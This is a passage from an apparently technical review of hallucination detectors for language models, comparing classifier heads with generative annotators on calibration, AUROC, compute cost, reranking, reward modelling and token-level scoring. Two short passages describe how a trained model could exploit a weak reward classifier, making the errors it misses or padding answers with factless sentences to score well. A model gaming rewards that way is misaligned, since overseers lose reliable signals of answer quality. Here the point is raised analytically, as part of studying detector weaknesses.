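Here p is the probability of the correct label, and γ controls the strength of the effect. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss on the treatise sentence (p = 0.22) is about 14 times the loss on an easy sentence (p = 0.9). With γ = 2, it is about 850 times as large. Focusing on hard sentences helps rare labels if their examples are harder, but it also gives more weight to sentences that human annotators labelled wrongly.

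Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, compared these methods on news stories with 103 possible topics, where one story can have several. They fine-tuned BERT five times with each method. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probabilities and how often the topics really applied:

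| Training method | Macro F1 | Calibration error, all topics | Calibration error, rare topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 67.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Same extra weight for every topic that applies | 68.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Extra weight based on topic frequency | 67.2 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Resampling | 68.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The improvements in F1 are at most 0.9 points, little more than the variation between runs. The effects on calibration are much clearer, as both kinds of weighting made it worse, as expected from the formula above, and focal loss improved it. Focal loss therefore seems a good first choice for ANAH, although identifying a news topic is easier than checking a claim.

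Class weights did better in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that classify cells. Averaged over nine settings, a class-balanced loss raised precision on rare classes by 0.031 and recall by 0.054. A loss that includes the frequency correction raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six losses tested. The paper concludes that this loss mostly moved the decision threshold and did little to help the model separate the classes.

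Another option is to train the whole model normally, then retrain only the head on balanced data. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) lists several versions of this method. Retraining the head on ANAH would take little compute, because the backbone processes each sentence only once and the 7B model's head has 16,384 weights. It can't help if the backbone's hidden states don't distinguish the labels.

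### TokenHD's weighted loss

Imbalance is usually worse for detectors that score every token, because even a hallucinated answer may have only a few wrong words. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* deals with this in its training method, TokenHD. Several language models mark the errors in each answer, and a weighted average of their marks gives each token a target a between 0 and 1. If the detector predicts s, the loss for that token is

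−[w₊ a ln s + w₋ (1 − a) ln(1 − s)]

Tokens with targets above a threshold β get the weight w₊, which is the share of tokens with targets at or below β. The other tokens get the weight w₋, which is the share with targets above β. Suppose 10 tokens in a 200-token answer are hallucinated, with targets of 1, and the rest have targets of 0. Then w₊ is 0.95 and w₋ is 0.05, so the 10 hallucinated tokens and the 190 others each have a total weight of 9.5.

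If an answer has no hallucinated tokens, w₋ is 0, so by this formula the answer has zero loss and the detector can't learn from it to avoid false alarms. The paper adds some error-free answers to the training data, so the actual code may calculate the shares over more than one answer.

To test the weighting, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math solutions, once with the weighting and once without. They compared the two detectors at settings where each left about 96% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. The weighted detector had a higher F1 on incorrect solutions in all four math benchmarks. The two had similar false-alarm rates on correct solutions, so the gain probably comes from better separating wrong tokens from correct ones, not just from flagging more tokens. Weighting is therefore worth trying on ANAH, though ANAH's labels are far less unbalanced.

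### Whether the probabilities are right

The frequency correction and the cost rule both need calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% really have that label. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

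ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m of the n predictions fall into bin m. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Temperature scaling, a simple repair, divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on validation data. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With T = 2, the treatise sentence's probabilities change from 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03 to 0.43, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.10. The order of the labels never changes, so temperature scaling alone won't make the classifier choose a rare label. But it raises the probability of hallucination from 0.36 to 0.47, which can matter when the threshold for flagging a sentence is set by weighing missed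 hallucinations against false alarms. Temperature scaling should come before the frequency correction, which would then put Contradictory well ahead, at 0.46 to 0.27.

Classifiers often become overconfident because their developers train them for too long. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains that people who pretrain language models usually stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while people who train classifiers watch accuracy and often continue past that point. ANAH's classifier was trained for only two epochs, so overtraining may not have been a serious problem. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can harm generative models too.

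Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured the calibration of their 3-billion-parameter Llama classifier. Its ECE was 0.094 on the patents with five classes and 0.017 on those with 14 categories. The lower figure averages 14 separate yes-or-no predictions, most of which are easy noes. Henning and colleagues show that such easy cases can hide errors. For example, a classifier might correctly give a category almost no probability for 950 of 1,000 documents and a probability of 0.9 for the other 50, of which only 30 belong to it. The yes predictions are overconfident by 30 percentage points, yet the ECE is only about 0.015. To avoid this, Henning and colleagues put yes and no predictions in separate bins and give every bin equal weight. A calibration measurement on ANAH would need something similar for its rare labels.

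It is less clear whether a head is better calibrated than written labels. Yousefiramandi and Cooney say that their written classifiers would need a calibration step, but they measured calibration only for the heads. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Generative or Discriminative?*, using small models without pretraining. On movie reviews with five levels of sentiment, an encoder with a linear head was well calibrated with any amount of training data, while a model that filled in a hidden label word matched it only with a lot of data. Henning and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT classifiers were better calibrated than prompted models with 70 billion or more parameters, but they hadn't fine-tuned the larger models.

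The result also depends on how we get a probability from a generative model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probability of the generated tokens from the confidence a model states in words, and notes that one can be well calibrated when the other isn't. ANAH's generative annotator may give a wrong label a very high token probability after copying the wrong passage. Counting the labels from many runs takes this into account. If 24 of 32 runs gave a label, its probability would be 0.75.

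Linear classifiers on hidden states can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small linear classifier predicted whether a model's forecasts were correct with an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's written probabilities. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence became competitive after a correction fitted to data, so any calibration advantage of classification heads may be easy to remove. A fair comparison would fine-tune the same pretrained model both ways and measure both results, which none of these studies did.

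### A bad threshold or weak evidence

Neither good calibration nor high accuracy means that a classifier can tell the labels apart. In the forecasting study, the two methods had almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758, although their calibration was very different. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) describes language models that had high accuracy but low AUROC after training on very unbalanced data, with as few as 3% to 5% positive examples. Changing the threshold can't fix such a model, and the paper used focal loss to try to avoid the problem.

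Measuring AUROC for each label against all the others would show which problem ANAH's classifier has. Adding a constant to the Contradictory score multiplies the odds of that label by the same factor for every sentence, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. A high AUROC with a recall of 29% would therefore point to a bad threshold, while a low one would mean that the classifier isn't getting enough evidence from the text.

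Ji and colleagues report neither AUROC nor calibration, but their confusion matrices allow a rough estimate of AUROC. If the scores of Contradictory sentences and of all others follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC for Contradictory is about 0.89 for the classifier and 0.93 for the generative annotator. A lower threshold could raise the classifier's recall to the generative annotator's 55%, but it would produce about 77 false alarms, compared with the generative annotator's 39. By this estimate, the classifier predicts Contradictory too rarely and also separates Contradictory sentences from the rest less well than the generative annotator does.

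The real curves may have a different shape, so calculating AUROC from the classifier's scores would be better. Precision also matters for the rarest label. If a classifier found all 28 No Fact sentences but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would raise 77 false alarms and have a precision of 27%, although its AUROC would be at least 0.95. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to such false alarms.

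## Running cost, and the uses that depend on it

A classifier that misses more hallucinations than an annotator that writes out its judgments could still be the better choice if it is much faster or cheaper to run. Ji and colleagues call their classifier's inference time "significantly shorter" but give no timings. We can estimate the difference from how a GPU works, though it depends on whether we count operations, waiting time or money.

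### Reading is fast and writing is slow

A GPU can process all the input tokens in parallel, but it needs a separate forward pass for each token the model generates.

Every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives a simple approximation for both reading and writing:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Attention adds computation because each token attends to the earlier ones. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, count 4d operations per layer for every pair of tokens, where d is the length of the hidden state. By this count, attention adds about 2% to InternLM2-7B's computation for an input of 1,000 tokens and 30% for one of 16,000, the longest that ANAH's settings allow.

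Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters reads 1,000 tokens and then writes an annotation of 100 tokens:

reading: 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 = 14 trillion operations
writing: 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 trillion operations

By this count, the written annotation takes only 10% more computation than the classifier's label, but the difference in time is far larger. Reading the 1,000 tokens takes at least 14 milliseconds on an H100 SXM5 GPU, which Nvidia rates at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The GPU loads each weight from memory once and uses it for all the tokens.

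To write, the GPU has to load all the weights again for every token. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, and the H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second. Loading them takes 4.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.014 milliseconds, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Writing 100 tokens takes at least 0.42 seconds:

| | Classifier | Written annotation |
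| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 14 trillion | 15.4 trillion |
| Shortest time on an H100 | 0.014 s | 0.43 s |

The annotation needs 1.1 times as many operations and about 30 times as long.

Prices fall between the two. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-6-sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading 1,000 tokens costs $0.002 and writing 100 costs $0.001, so the annotation adds 50% to the bill. Real checks often have more input per written token. In *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of hallucinated code-review comments, the simplest written check averaged about 3,000 input tokens and 85 output tokens. It cost $0.004 with GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with Gemini 3.

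The classifier saves computation because it produces only a label instead of a full annotation. Its smaller output head saves almost nothing. Applying InternLM2's vocabulary head once takes about 0.76 billion operations, or 0.005% of the work of reading 1,000 tokens. A model that answers with a one-token label gets that token from the same pass that reads the input, so it is practically as fast as a classifier.

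### Batches shrink the gap

A GPU can also write annotations for a batch of sentences at once, loading the weights only once per step for the whole batch. With 32 sentences, the minimum writing time falls from 0.42 seconds to about 13 milliseconds per sentence. Reading still takes 14 milliseconds per sentence, because arithmetic already limited its speed. The written annotator then takes only about twice as long as the classifier, plus some time to load the stored results of earlier tokens.

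So the classifier has a large advantage when someone is waiting for one answer, and a much smaller one when a team labels a large collection overnight. Batching also made it practical for Gu and colleagues to annotate each sentence 32 times and take a vote. In the 7B example, 32 annotations of the same input would take about 59 trillion operations, 4.2 times as many as the classifier, but the GPU could generate them in parallel in little more time than it takes to generate one.

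Montgomery and colleagues measured the same effect. They ran a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 to solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Generating one solution took 273 seconds, and generating four in a batch took 288. Batching did not speed up their classifier, which took 0.05 seconds for one solution and 1.66 seconds for 32.

### A measured comparison on mathematics

The main purpose of that study was to compare two ways of checking solutions. The classifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose vocabulary head the researchers had replaced with a small two-layer head that returns one score. The written checker, Heimdall, has 32 billion parameters and reasons at length before it gives a verdict. These are the costs for 32 solutions to one problem:

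| | Operations | Time on an H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 s |
| Classifier | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.66 s |
| Heimdall, one check per solution | 3.1 × 10^16 | not given |
| Heimdall, two checks per solution | about 6.2 × 10^16 | 3,424 s |

Heimdall needed 76 times as many operations as the classifier for one check per solution. Most of the gap comes from its size, since it has about 21 times as many parameters. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes mainly from the number of tokens each checker processes. Heimdall writes a long argument, while the classifier reads only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning that led to it. A written check by a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be a fairer comparison, though it might be much less accurate.

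The gap in time is about 2,000-fold with two checks per solution, or roughly 1,000-fold per check. It is much larger than the gap in operations because writing uses the processor inefficiently.

The classifier ran at about 250 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the H100's rated speed. At that rate, reading 1,000 tokens with the 7B model would take 57 milliseconds instead of 14. Writing one annotation would take about eight times as long as producing a label if the GPU generated text at its maximum speed, and longer if it didn't. ANAH's annotations are short, so its classifier can't save nearly as much as the one for mathematics did.

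### When the saving nearly vanishes

If the generative model writes only a label, there is little left to save. Yousefiramandi and Cooney timed their patent classifiers on an Nvidia L4, a smaller GPU. The figures are patents processed per second:

| Model | Five classes, head | Five classes, written | 14 categories, head | 14 categories, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.54 | 3.54 | 3.58 | 2.34 |
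| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With the 3B model, the head was 11% faster on five classes and 18% faster on 14 categories. The 7B results are odd because the head was three times as fast on one dataset but slightly slower on the other. A second version of Mistral showed the same pattern in its written results, so something in the setup probably differed between the datasets. BERT-sized encoders processed 36 to 93 patents per second in the same tests.

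The heads also trained faster. With the 3B model on five classes, they processed 3.04 patents per second, compared with 1.05 for written labels. Generating labels one token at a time can't explain this gap, because during training the model receives the correct label text and predicts all its tokens in parallel. But the written versions had longer prompts, which listed the possible labels, and larger LoRA matrices. These differences may explain the slower training, as well as part of the gap in the first table row, where written labels were 22% slower.

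A written label is therefore worth testing before anyone replaces the output head to save money. A model that writes its label can still be asked for evidence later. Nayakanti and colleagues trained a model on contract verdicts alone, and it could still provide evidence.

### What the text is worth

Someone who receives only the classifier's four scores has to find the relevant passage, work out which words are wrong, and decide whether to trust the label.

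The passage is often the most useful part of the text that a generative annotator adds. ANAH's annotations contain no written argument, so the passage is also the only reason provided for the label. A person who reads it can see why the Contradictory label on Khayyam's treatise is open to dispute, which they could not tell from the four scores. Having the passage also saves time, as Kryściński and colleagues found with their highlights.

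Software can use a correction to repair the answer, but the repaired sentence also needs checking. ANAH's correction replaces the invented title with "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The corrected sentence still describes that book as a major work in geometry, although the cited passage only lists it. Corrections also seem to be the hardest part to get right. When Ji and colleagues compared GPT-4's drafts with the final human annotations, agreement was 87.0% for labels, 85.4% for passages and 79.0% for corrections.

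The case for the classifier is strongest when a team needs only the share of hallucinated sentences in a large collection, or a score for ranking answers, because none of this text is useful for either purpose.

### Choosing among many answers

One such use is reranking: a model writes many answers to a question, and an annotator picks the one with the fewest hallucinations. Gu and colleagues generated 36 answers per question on HaluEval and kept the answer with the lowest share of sentences that their annotator labelled Contradictory or Unverifiable. They then scored the chosen answers with an entailment model, among other measures:

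| Model that wrote the answers | Entailment score before | After reranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B | 25.00 | 37.01 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 31.25 | 36.03 |

In the paper's text, the rise from 25.00 to 37.01 is reported for LLaMA2-7B, but in its results table, shown here, it is listed under InternLM2-7B. Both models improved either way. Three other measures of agreement with the correct answers or documents rose by only 0.7 to 2.6 points, so the entailment score makes the improvement look largest.

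They used the generative annotator for this. If each answer has three sentences, one question requires 108 checks. With 1,000 input tokens per check and the reading speed that Montgomery and colleagues measured, a 7B classifier would need about 6 seconds on an H100. The written annotator would need about 50 seconds if it handled the sentences one by one, or perhaps 8 seconds if it handled them in batches. Either design is fast enough for reranking with short annotations, unless a user is waiting for the answer.

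The classifier's scores can also break ties. A three-sentence answer can only have between zero and three sentences labelled as hallucinated, so many of the 36 answers will tie if they are ranked by counting labels. If two answers have every sentence labelled No Hallucination, but one contains a sentence with a 0.36 probability of being hallucinated and the other has none above 0.05, the second is the safer choice. The generative annotator could provide similar information by voting on each sentence repeatedly, but this would cost more.

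Ranking answers by their share of hallucinated sentences also has a loophole. Sentences labeled "No Fact" count as free of hallucination, so adding polite remarks improves an answer's score, and an answer with no factual claims gets a perfect score. A practical ranking would also need to measure whether the answer addresses the question.

### The top score can lose to a vote

Picking the single best-scored candidate becomes risky as the number of candidates grows, because there are more chances for a wrong one to get a very high score by mistake. Montgomery and colleagues compared this method with majority voting, which ignores the classifier and takes the most common final answer. They also tried adding up the classifier's scores for all solutions with the same answer. With 32 solutions per problem, the percentages correct were:

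| Test | One solution | Most common answer | Top-scored solution | Highest summed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 56.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

Picking the top-scored solution did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests, while summing the scores for each answer won on all four tests. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and two give the answer 7, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The top-scored solution gives 7, but the sums are 1.7 for 12 and 1.1 for 7, so summing picks 12. If the scores were all 0.2 for 12 and both 0.8 for 7, the sums would be 0.6 and 1.6, and summing would pick the minority answer, which might or might not be correct.

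The classifier's low compute use matters because computing power used for checking is unavailable for generating solutions. With a total of up to about 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem, the researchers got better results by generating more solutions and scoring them with little compute than by using Heimdall's written checks. With larger budgets, extra solutions helped less and the written checks gave better results.

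This method doesn't transfer directly to hallucination, because two long answers almost never match word for word. An engineer could instead count how many of the 36 candidates make the same claim and combine that count with the classifier's scores. If only one candidate mentions the "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle", that is a reason to doubt it, even if its score is good. But a model can repeat the same false claim in most of its answers, and then the count would support the error.

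A small scorer can also be trained to imitate one that needs more computation. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined many reward models and prompted judges, weighting each based on its estimated accuracy. They then trained a 400-million-parameter encoder to reproduce the combined scores. The encoder kept 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for checking. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained a small encoder to imitate one of their larger patent classifiers, it lost at most 1.5 F1 points.

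The same approach could work for ANAH, since the ANAH-v2 annotator has already labelled more than 800,000 sentences. A classifier trained on them would inherit the annotator's mistakes, but it might close much of the accuracy gap without adding to the running cost per sentence.

### Rewards for training

Ji and colleagues also meant their classifier to serve as a reward model in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring text more likely.

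If the whole Khayyam answer received one score, training would penalize the supported opening sentence along with the invented treatise. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) addresses this by assigning rewards to shorter segments, such as sentences, and using separate reward models for different kinds of error. ANAH's classifier fits this design because its probabilities can serve as a reward at the end of each sentence.

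Later work also uses sentence labels without reinforcement learning. *Mask-DPO* (2025) builds on DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Mask-DPO leaves out the hallucinated sentences of the preferred answer and the correct sentences of the rejected one, so the model doesn't learn to repeat an error just because the rest of the answer was better. The method needs only a label for each sentence, and these can be produced before training starts, so the annotator can be a slow one that writes out its answers.

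Speed matters more in reinforcement learning, because training can't continue until the reward model has scored the new text. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) describes a small training run with about 20,000 prompts and four answers to each, which required about 117,000 comparisons. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its judgments and could handle 200 requests per minute, so judging every comparison would have taken almost ten hours.

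Besides being inexpensive to run, a reward model has to hold up when training pushes the language model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The 20B ANAH classifier found only 29% of Contradictory sentences. Training against it could teach a language model to make the errors the classifier misses, or to write more No Fact sentences if these count as harmless. Ji and colleagues did not try the classifier as a reward, so we don't know how quickly this would happen.

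### Sending only doubtful sentences to a written check

A two-stage system tries to combine the strengths of both designs. The classifier labels every sentence, and a slower annotator checks a share r of them. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per sentence, the average cost is

c₁ + r c₂

In the 7B example, at the reading speed measured on mathematics, the classifier takes 57 milliseconds per sentence and a single written annotation takes about 475. If a quarter of the sentences go on to written annotation, the average is 176 milliseconds, 37% of the time for annotating every sentence. But in batches of 32, a written annotation takes only about 70 milliseconds per sentence. The two-stage system then averages about 75, so it would be faster to skip the classifier and annotate every sentence.

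The second stage wastes time mainly by processing the document again. A model that keeps both output heads might avoid this by generating the annotation from the states it has already computed. Without that reuse, a two-stage system is worthwhile when responses must be fast, when the written annotation is long, or when the second model is much larger than the first.

The choice of sentences to send on matters as much as their number. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tests a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, sends on everything the first stage flags. Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter detector, judged 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 reread all the ones it flagged. Only 36% to 57% of the flags were correct, because Lynx also flagged refusals and incomplete answers, which GPT-5 then separated from the hallucinations. Lynx also writes out its reasoning, so the second stage was meant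 more to improve accuracy than to save time.

Sending just the flagged sentences to a generative annotator works only if the classifier misses very few hallucinations. The 20B ANAH classifier flagged only 63% of the hallucinated test sentences, so the combined system could catch at most 63%, while the generative annotator alone found 78%. An engineer would first have to lower the classifier's threshold substantially, or also send the annotator the sentences that the classifier scored with low confidence.

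### Does low confidence find the errors?

The second option requires the classifier to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model that reads two answers and scores which is better from the hidden state at the last token. DeepSeek-R1 took over when the model was uncertain. These are the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs |
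| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to the judge provided two thirds of the possible improvement. It took almost half as long as judging every pair, because the judge spent more time on the uncertain ones. Random selection did worse in the same time, reaching only 89.1% when 42.5% of the pairs were sent on, which took 541 seconds.

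Their measure of uncertainty estimates how far the hidden state lies from those of the training examples, not just whether the probability is close to 0.5. The researchers reason that a judge can help with unfamiliar examples, but not with pairs on which people disagree. ANAH contains both kinds. An annotator that writes out its judgments might find a passage that the classifier overlooked, but it can't settle whether a book missing from an incomplete list contradicts the document.

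The gains also carried over to training but were small. A model trained with the 8B scorer alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. The win rate was 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of cases, and 28.5% when it handled a similar number chosen at random.

For hallucination itself, the evidence is mixed. Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims their verdict-only model was unsure about to a frontier language model that costs 187 times as much. This did no better than sending it the same number of randomly chosen claims. The two models disagreed on only about 75 of the 495 claims (15.2%), so the test could have missed a moderate benefit. The two-stage system was cheaper than the frontier model alone but let more unsupported claims through.

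*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the same verdict-only model on more general judging tasks, with more encouraging results. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would send 1,106 of 4,850 items to GPT-6, and GPT-6 did better than the small model only on those items. Where the small model's confidence was below 0.6, it got 96 items wrong, and GPT-6 got 63 of those right.

### A second opinion without any writing

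The second stage doesn't have to write. Liu and colleagues tested five "decision models", which return a probability for each label and no text, on 9,852 items with five kinds of hallucination. The kind closest to ANAH's covers answers that conflict with a supplied document or go beyond it. The best decision model, pplx, tied with gpt-6-sol there:

| | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, both classes counted equally | 82.7% | 82.7% |
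| Hallucinated answers missed | 31.5% | 5.9% |
| Other answers wrongly flagged | 3.2% | 28.8% |
| Cost for 2,675 answers | $0.09 | $10.97 |
| Average time per answer | 0.34 s | 2.00 s |

gpt-6-sol cost 122 times as much to run as pplx, mainly because its input tokens cost 100 times as much. Output length explains little of the difference, since gpt-6-sol also gave only a verdict and a probability, without an explanation. The two models tied in accuracy, but pplx missed many hallucinations, while gpt-6-sol raised many false alarms.

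The researchers then sent the answers pplx was least confident about to a second decision model. This raised accuracy to 84.6%, 1.9 points above gpt-6-sol, at a few percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. They chose what share of answers to send using the same answers they measured accuracy on, but choosing it on separate answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Extra decision models helped little or not at all on contradictions within a text and violations of instructions, where gpt-6-sol stayed 4 to 7 points ahead.

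A second stage can help only if it is better than the first on the items it receives. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that most two-stage systems on general decision tasks were no more accurate than the better of their two stages. In one case, the first model was right 59.7% of the time and the second 72.5%. The best threshold sent about 95% of the items to the second model, so the first was of almost no use. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two-stage systems that matched the best language model usually cost less than half as much. Systems with inexpensive second stages beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

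A stronger checker may not help with the hardest errors either. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Errors by strong models were harder to detect than errors by weak ones. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than a 7-billion-parameter checker, because neither caught many errors. ANAH's errors come from GPT-3.5 and an early 7B model, so both of its annotators would probably catch a smaller share of current models' errors.

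### Skipping checks altogether

Some systems save money by first deciding which texts need a check. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a classifier that reads only the user's request and skips hallucination checking for tasks such as creative writing, which make up 40% to 60% of requests. A token-level detector then examines the remaining answers, and a third model explains what the detector finds. Similar filtering would save almost nothing on ANAH, where only about 2% of sentences are No Fact, but an ordinary chat service receives many requests that need no fact-checking.

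*HalluScan* (2026) uses features such as answer length and the presence of numbers to choose between a cheap entailment classifier and methods that generate several answers for comparison. Sending 40% of the questions to the classifier cut the cost of checking by a factor of about 1.7, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634. The saving does not justify the loss, since the more expensive method was already not very accurate. Unlike these features, which show only how risky a question looks, a classifier's own scores also depend on what the document says about the sentence.

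## Scoring tokens, and keeping both output heads

ANAH's classifier gives each sentence one set of scores. A token-level detector applies its head at every token of the answer, so it can also show where in the sentence the problem is. The head usually has a single row of weights w and a bias b, and gives token i this probability of being hallucinated:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b),  σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

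For example, a score z of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88. The extra scores take almost no extra compute, but the labels take more work because someone has to mark which words are wrong.

One probability per token can't distinguish contradictory claims from unverifiable ones, or a No Fact sentence from a supported one. Four outputs per token would separate them. Some errors also have no wrong word to mark, such as when a sentence invents a relationship between two real people.

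The highest score may not fall on the wrong word either. In a GPT-style model, the score for "decimal" can't depend on "system", because that word comes later. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that signs of a hallucination may appear before the wrong token or only after it.

### From token scores to a sentence label

An engineer has to combine the token scores to get a sentence label. These examples use six tokens each, counting the full stop and splitting the year in two. The scores are invented, and the document is assumed to say that Khayyam died in 1131. The first rule flags a sentence if its highest score is above 0.5, the second if its mean score is above 0.3, and the third if at least two tokens score above 0.5.

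| Sentence | Token scores | Correct label | Maximum | Mean | Tokens above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khayyam developed the decimal system. | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.90, 0.80, 0.05 | hallucinated | 0.90, flagged | 0.37, flagged | 2, flagged |
| He died in 1141. | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.85, 0.05 | hallucinated | 0.85, flagged | 0.20, missed | 1, missed |
| He solved cubic equations geometrically. | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 | supported | 0.60, false alarm | 0.16, passed | 1, passed |
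| His work influenced later geometers. | 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | supported | 0.40, passed | 0.35, false alarm | 0, passed |

The maximum catches the one-token error in the year, but a single stray high score causes a false alarm. False alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If each supported token has an independent 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, the maximum wrongly flags 6% of six-token sentences, 22% of 25-token sentences and 87% of 200-token answers.

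The mean has the opposite problem. If the sentence about the decimal system continued with 12 correct tokens that each scored 0.05, its mean would fall from 0.37 to 0.16 and the error would go unnoticed. Requiring two high-scoring tokens prevents one stray score from flagging a sentence, but it also misses any error that is one token long.

Many detectors use the maximum of the token scores. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), for example, counts an answer as hallucinated if any of its tokens is. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared the maximum with the mean in a slightly different design. The network turns each token's hidden state into 256 features, combines each feature across the tokens, and scores the result once. On short answers to factual questions, taking the maximum of each feature beat taking the mean in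 all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on average.

They attribute the difference to dilution. If only two of 100 tokens contain evidence of an error, averaging divides both that evidence and the training signal by 50. But the maximum needs features that the network has learned for the task. When they took it over the raw hidden states, it did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations. This might also explain why it did worse in the patent experiments of Yousefiramandi and Cooney, who pooled raw states too.

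Another way to deal with stray scores is to smooth them first, as *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) does. The method assumes that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label, since people mark hallucinations as continuous passages. It weights every possible sequence of labels for the answer by how well the sequence fits the token scores, then multiplies that weight by p for each pair of neighbours with the same label and by 1 − p for each pair with different labels. A token's new score is the total weight of the sequences that label it hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all sequences.

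With p = 0.93, the paper's setting for scoring whole answers, the stray 0.60 in the table falls to 0.02. The score for the wrong year falls from 0.85 to 0.06, and the top score for the decimal system from 0.90 to 0.31. Smoothing separates the three sentences more clearly, but the old cutoff of 0.5 would now miss both errors, so the engineer has to choose a new one. In tests on answers with marked hallucinations, smoothing raised token-level AUROC from 0.916 to 0.937. When each answer was scored by its highest token score, AUROC rose only from 0.901 to 0.908.

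### TokenHD: small detectors for mathematical errors

TokenHD, the method in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trains Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of a solution to a mathematics problem. The errors include wrong calculations and invalid inferences, and there is no reference document. The results therefore show what token scoring can do in general, but may not carry over to checking an answer against an article.

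The training labels come from other models. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four critic models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) flagged passages as wrong by quoting them. Only 64% of the quotations matched the solution exactly, so o4-mini corrected the quotations, which raised the share of exact matches to 98%.

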